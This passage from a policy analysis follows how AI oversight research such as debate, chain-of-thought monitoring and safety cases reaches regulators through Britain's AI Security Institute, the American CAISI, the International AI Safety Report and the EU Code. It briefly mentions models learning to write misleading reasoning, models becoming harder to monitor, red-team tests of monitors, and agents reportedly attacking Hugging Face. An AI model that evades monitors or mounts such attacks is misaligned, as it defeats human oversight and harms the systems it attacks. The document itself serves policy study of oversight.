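CSIS instead suggests that governments and companies developed these rules together because the same people were involved in most of them. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote the California report. This overlap would explain how research terms reached the Code so quickly. It also means that similar rules in California and Brussels are not independent evidence that an idea is sound.

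Seven ideas are too few to tell these explanations apart. Most of the successful ones were fairly cheap to start on, at least partly measurable, familiar to developers and backed by people close to the drafting. Debate has had able promoters, including AISI's chief scientist, but it lacks the other advantages. A lower cost might not be enough on its own, since the Code's drafters weakened their encouragement even for cheaper methods. In the third draft they promised to "support their wider adoption", but in the final text they only call these methods worth considering for wider adoption.

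Chain-of-thought access is the most useful precedent for oversight researchers because it entered the Code while the science was unsettled and some companies were still hiding their models' reasoning. The Code treats it mainly as something to disclose or let evaluators see, and sets no minimum standard of legibility. Debate could enter law in a similar way if developers had to explain how they train models on work that their own staff cannot reliably check. A developer could comply without using debate, but it would have to say what it does instead.

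## AI safety institutes and international reports as intermediaries

The AI research conference NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025 (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). Officials can read only a handful of such papers. An oversight method is more likely to reach them through an intermediary that turns technical research into advice they can use. METR did this for company safety frameworks, and RAND did it for the security of model weights. For oversight methods, the main candidates are the government institutes that test AI models and the international reports that summarise the research.

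### The AI Security Institute

AISI, founded in November 2023, is part of the British government's science department. It tests frontier models before their release, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that these tests have exposed dozens of vulnerabilities. Its technical staff of more than 100 includes former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees. The staff can judge whether an oversight experiment is sound, and they see commercial models earlier than most researchers do.

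AISI's recent work on monitoring shows what an intermediary can add to a published experiment. In May 2026 it warned that AI systems might become harder to oversee, and its researchers then used their pre-release tests to track the properties that make models easy to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. These results strengthen the case for repeating tests on each new model. AISI released the paper on 2 December with a shorter article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and a *Technical primer* (2026) for readers new to the subject. According to the primer, researchers still have a poor understanding of how well many monitoring techniques work.

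AISI's alignment team also decides which oversight research to encourage. Its agenda starts from the view that no known technical safeguard is reliable for AI beyond roughly human level. The team sketches a safety case for a promising method and looks for steps that lack evidence. It then tries to restate each gap as a problem that specialists in other fields, such as complexity theorists, could solve without studying the whole method. For example, human judges may be consistently wrong about a small, unknown share of questions. The team wants debate rules that detect when those errors would change the final answer, and that report uncertainty when they would.

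The team wants theory and experiments to show that each method works, and engineering to make it cheap. This is close to the kind of demonstration that hopeful researchers have in mind. The team also proposes a tougher test than most published experiments. A red team would train a model to have bad goals, using limited computation. Other researchers would apply the alignment method without knowing what the red team had done, then measure how much of the bad behaviour remained. A regulator could understand the result without following the theory. One reader who commented on the agenda did not expect debate to work, but still thought solving the smaller problems would be useful.

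AISI also funds outside research. AISI's *The Alignment Project* awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives applicants two goals: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. Monitoring serves the first goal, and training with debate serves the second. In February 2026 a second round seemed likely later in the year, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), but AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants.

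### Access and money from the companies it tests

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, and that this arrangement has been under threat. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) says AISI is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A developer that expected test results to lead to stricter rules could stop cooperating.

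Some of the companies also help to fund AISI's grants. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, among the project's advisers. The grants go to outside researchers, so funding them probably gives the companies less influence over AISI than controlling access to their models does. AISI has also published findings that developers are unlikely to have welcomed, including the December results on monitoring. But outsiders can't tell what it would have found if it had a right to test every model.

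AISI has ministers' attention, as Burnham showed when he read aloud from its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Few researchers could get a prime minister to read from their papers. But the passage he read was about the risk and did not recommend a method for reducing it.

Guidance is a more likely route for a particular method. In October, AISI published technical guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models, as Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. Developers can ignore such guidance, but a court might consider it when judging whether they took reasonable care.

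### The American centre and the international network

The United States also had an AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under its new mandate, CAISI is the industry's main contact in government for testing and makes voluntary agreements with developers. It concentrates on capabilities that threaten national security, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. It also assesses foreign models and tries to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. This mandate gives it less scope than AISI has for research on supervising very capable systems. But CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency, so it can influence technical standards more directly.

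The American government has also delayed releases to test models. Before GPT-5.6 launched publicly in July 2026, the government asked OpenAI to limit a preview to trusted partners while it assessed the model's capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). By mid-August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but decided not to publish it, *AISN #79* (2026) reports. Outside researchers therefore can't design a demonstration to fit the framework. If the government based a binding rule on it, a court could object to the secrecy, as one did when EPA failed to disclose its cement tests in time.

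Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. An international network of these institutes first met in November 2024. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no power over developers, but its members could agree on a common test for monitors, including how strong the red team must be. The EU's AI Office, which belongs to the network, could then use that test when enforcing the AI Act.

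### What the International AI Safety Report tells governments

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a summary of research on advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the group that writes it. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), set out to identify where scientists agreed, where they disagreed and what they did not know. More than 100 experts helped produce the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. AISI provides part of the secretariat. The reports make no policy recommendations.

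The safeguards section of the 2026 edition has two sentences about the results of scalable oversight research. Bengio and colleagues write that methods for helping people judge complex work with AI assistance "currently have limited reliability". They add that the public does not know how far developers use these methods to train the most advanced models.

They cite nine works, including several on debate and AISI's debate safety case sketch. Some contain encouraging results that the summary leaves out. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74 per cent after hearing from a single consultant. In 2024 OpenAI researchers reported that an AI critic caught more of the bugs they had planted in code than paid human reviewers did, although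 it also reported bugs that did not exist. "Limited reliability" is a fair overall judgement, but an official can't learn from it where a method helped, by how much or with what drawbacks.

Bengio and colleagues are more positive about monitoring. They describe reading a model's chain of thought as an effective way to spot flaws in its reasoning, and checking its internal activity as an efficient way to detect deception. They also warn that both can be unreliable, and that a model trained to write harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. In their table of safeguards, they note that content filters need extra computation but don't say how much, so an official who wanted to know whether a company could afford a monitor would need another source.

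The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) is cautious about safety cases too. It reports that few developers have adopted them and that experts disagree about whether they suit general-purpose AI.

This caution could reduce the pressure on companies. A developer's lawyer could quote "limited reliability" to argue that no reasonable company would depend on AI-assisted judging, even if researchers had since published a better method. But the report is unlikely to make officials overconfident. The 2026 edition warns that even effective safeguards do not ensure safety, because developers may not adopt them or may apply them badly.

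It also warns against waiting for certainty. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and acting too late an "evidence dilemma". The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, made a similar point in its preliminary July report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Legislators may find the lack of public information about scalable oversight more useful than the verdict on its reliability, because that lack is a reason to require disclosure.

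A yearly report also becomes outdated quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause a loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Humans did not lose control in the extreme sense used in the report, but the attack showed that agents could already coordinate a serious break-in. The report also gave some warning, noting that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Yearly publication delays coverage of new oversight results too. Carro and colleagues' evidence that debate helps people judge unfamiliar subjects came too late for the 2026 edition.

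The report is indirectly linked to one statute, SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which shaped that law, drew on the 2025 edition for its account of the risks.

### People who worked on several of these texts

Several people who summarise research for governments have also helped write rules. The table lists five who worked on both the 2026 international report and the EU's Code.

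| Person | Role in the international report | Role in drafting the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Chair, technical risk mitigation |
| Daniel Privitera | Special adviser to the chair | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation |
| Marietje Schaake | Senior adviser | Chair, governance |
| Markus Anderljung | Informal reviewer | Vice-chair, governance |
| Rishi Bommasani | Member of the writing group | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright |

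Scott Singer and Stephen Casper also belong to the writing group. Singer co-wrote the California report with Bommasani and others, and Casper wrote about calls for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. At AISI, Marie Buhl worked on both the debate sketch and the December paper on monitoring.

Despite this overlap, the Code does not include debate. The drafters may have thought that debate was not ready, which would fit the 2026 report's assessment. People who bring research to government also choose which research to bring, so an oversight researcher may have to convince them before any official hears of the method.

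Asatani and colleagues found no central group of authors in AI, but a small one now seems to be forming around these texts. Officials then have an obvious group to consult, but they also risk copying its mistakes into several sets of rules.

### A proposal for scientific consensus

Bommasani argues that the international report is the best available synthesis of the evidence, but that no institution exists to help AI researchers agree on what the evidence means for policy. He wants NeurIPS to take this on because it attracts researchers from across the field and has a strong reputation outside it.

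His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its authors meet repeatedly to reach agreement by discussion, without voting. They express uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66 per cent. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents their findings. A verdict such as "limited reliability" would be more useful to officials if its authors had to attach numbers to it, as the IPCC does.

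One of Bommasani's examples is the AI Act, which requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art" even though researchers have not agreed on which evaluations qualify. He suggests that they try to agree on which tests are valid and reliable, and on what those tests cost. For a monitor, they could agree on who attacks it, which harmful actions the attackers plant and how to calculate the compute overhead. Such an agreement would give the AI Office a common test, which it currently lacks.

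Bommasani expects many researchers to object that NeurIPS should not involve itself in policy. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy, and that it could limit itself to questions that depend on scientific expertise, such as which evaluations to trust, rather than whether governments should regulate AI at all. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

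Industry influence is a harder problem. NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding, and many of their employees attend. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, and neutral replacements are harder to find when a large part of the field has a stake in what counts as state of the art.

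Consensus can also hide the most serious possibilities. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that IPCC reports favour expected outcomes, for which scientists can agree on numbers, and may exclude or play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which scalable oversight is largely meant to address. A panel might therefore agree on how to test today's monitors but say little about supervising superhuman systems.

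The IPCC is also slow, having completed six full assessments in 37 years. Bommasani proposes quicker and cheaper trials: a year-round working group, a conference track for surveys of the evidence, and public debates with polls of researchers before and after the conference. The polls could cover whether a given test of monitors is sound. If researchers split evenly, the AI Office would at least know that a provider's claim to be at the state of the art was open to challenge.
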